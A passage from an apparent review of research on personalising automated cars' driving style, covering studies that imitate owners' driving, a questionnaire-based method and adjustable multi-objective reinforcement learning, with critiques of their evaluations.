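Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume that a driver's parameters stay the same while the car observes them. If the parameters change, a long record makes the car slower to correct its estimate. In the merge example, after five merges in which a driver went first, the car would estimate that the driver is almost certainly bold. If the driver then became cautious, it would take five merges in which the driver yielded to bring that estimate back to 50%. Giving old observations less weight would help, but the car would then learn less about drivers who do not change.

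### Cars that copy their owners

An owner gives the car much more to learn from than a stranger does. For *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 hours of driving by 50 people in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove the same four routes of about a kilometre, two of them eight times and the other two twice. Dong and colleagues described each person's style by the ten measures that differed most between drivers, and compared styles with a similarity score that is 1 when two distributions match exactly.

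To personalise a car, researchers in one study took a network that had already learned to drive and retrained only its last part, which outputs the trajectory. This brought ten measures of its driving style closer to the owner's.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| One person's drives with each other | 0.941 |
| Different people | 0.681 |
| Owner and standard car | 0.665 |
| Owner and personalised car | 0.680 |

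Personalisation made the car's driving slightly more similar to its owner's for most drivers. It closed about 5% of the gap between how closely the standard car matched the owner's driving and how closely owners matched their own. The personalised car resembled its owner about as much as another person would.

Dong and colleagues also retrained the network on groups of aggressive, normal and conservative drivers and chose the closest version for each driver. These versions scored about 0.61 to 0.62, below the car with no personalisation. Choosing from three versions should not do that much worse than using one average, so the training data for the groups may have matched these drivers poorly. In another comparison, a version based on IRL had the lowest score of the five methods they tried.

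In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to work from less data. They recorded 30 people driving in 20 simulated scenarios and gave them a questionnaire about their background and driving habits. They trained a network to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers that matched that person's driving and differed from other people's. The car needs only the questionnaire from a new owner.

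They trained the system on 25 people and reported results for two of them and two new people. The program sorted all the drivers into clusters and checked whether the car's driving fell into its owner's cluster. The clusters matched in 11 of 12 test drives for each person from the training group and 10 of 12 for each new person. These results are good, but they do not show that the car had learned its owner's individual style, because a car given only the owner's cluster could do equally well.

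The system also takes spoken-style instructions such as "I'm late for work", so the owner can report changes that the car could not otherwise detect. Compared with conservative instructions, aggressive ones raised the average speed from 6.2 to 7.7 m/s and cut the average travel time from 47 to 27 seconds. A language model generated the reward weights for each instruction and experts reviewed them, so these weights are not learned from the owner's driving.

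### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

People's own driving may be a poor guide to how they want an automated car to drive them. A driver who follows closely knows when she is about to brake, but as a passenger she doesn't know when the car will brake.

The evidence that people like personalised cars does not resolve this objection. In Dong and colleagues' study, 50 participants compared the personalised and standard versions, and 76% preferred the personalised one on the first route and 72% on the second. But personalisation had raised the car's general driving score from 58 to 70, so participants may have preferred it because it drove better. Dong and colleagues take these preferences as support for their similarity score, but similarity is different from what people want as passengers. Wang and colleagues asked ten evaluators how closely the car's driving resembled a person's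 own, but did not ask whether they would want to ride in it.

Researchers could test whether people want an automated car to drive as they do by letting them ride in three equally competent, unlabelled versions: one that copies their own driving, one that copies somebody else's, and one that drives more gently than they do. If people chose the gentle version over the one that copies them, learning a cost function from their driving would be the wrong way to personalise their car.

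An automated car's driving style also affects other road users. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the car completed 67% of its routes with aggressive instructions and 72% with conservative ones. In emergency-braking scenarios, telling one owner's car to drive aggressively cut its driving score from 95 to 84. Owners who want their cars to copy their own risky driving may therefore have to accept limits.

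In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) train a car with randomly drawn weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, without copying human drivers. The user can change the weights during a trip. A separate part of the reward, for avoiding collisions and staying in lane, does not depend on the user's choice. At one simulated junction, the sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness and at 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort.

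This lets someone who drives fast ask for a gentle ride. The user must also work out what a weight of 0.6 on comfort will feel like, which is easier to judge from a short trial than from a number. The driving still needs work, since the best version completed only 57% of a test route on average.
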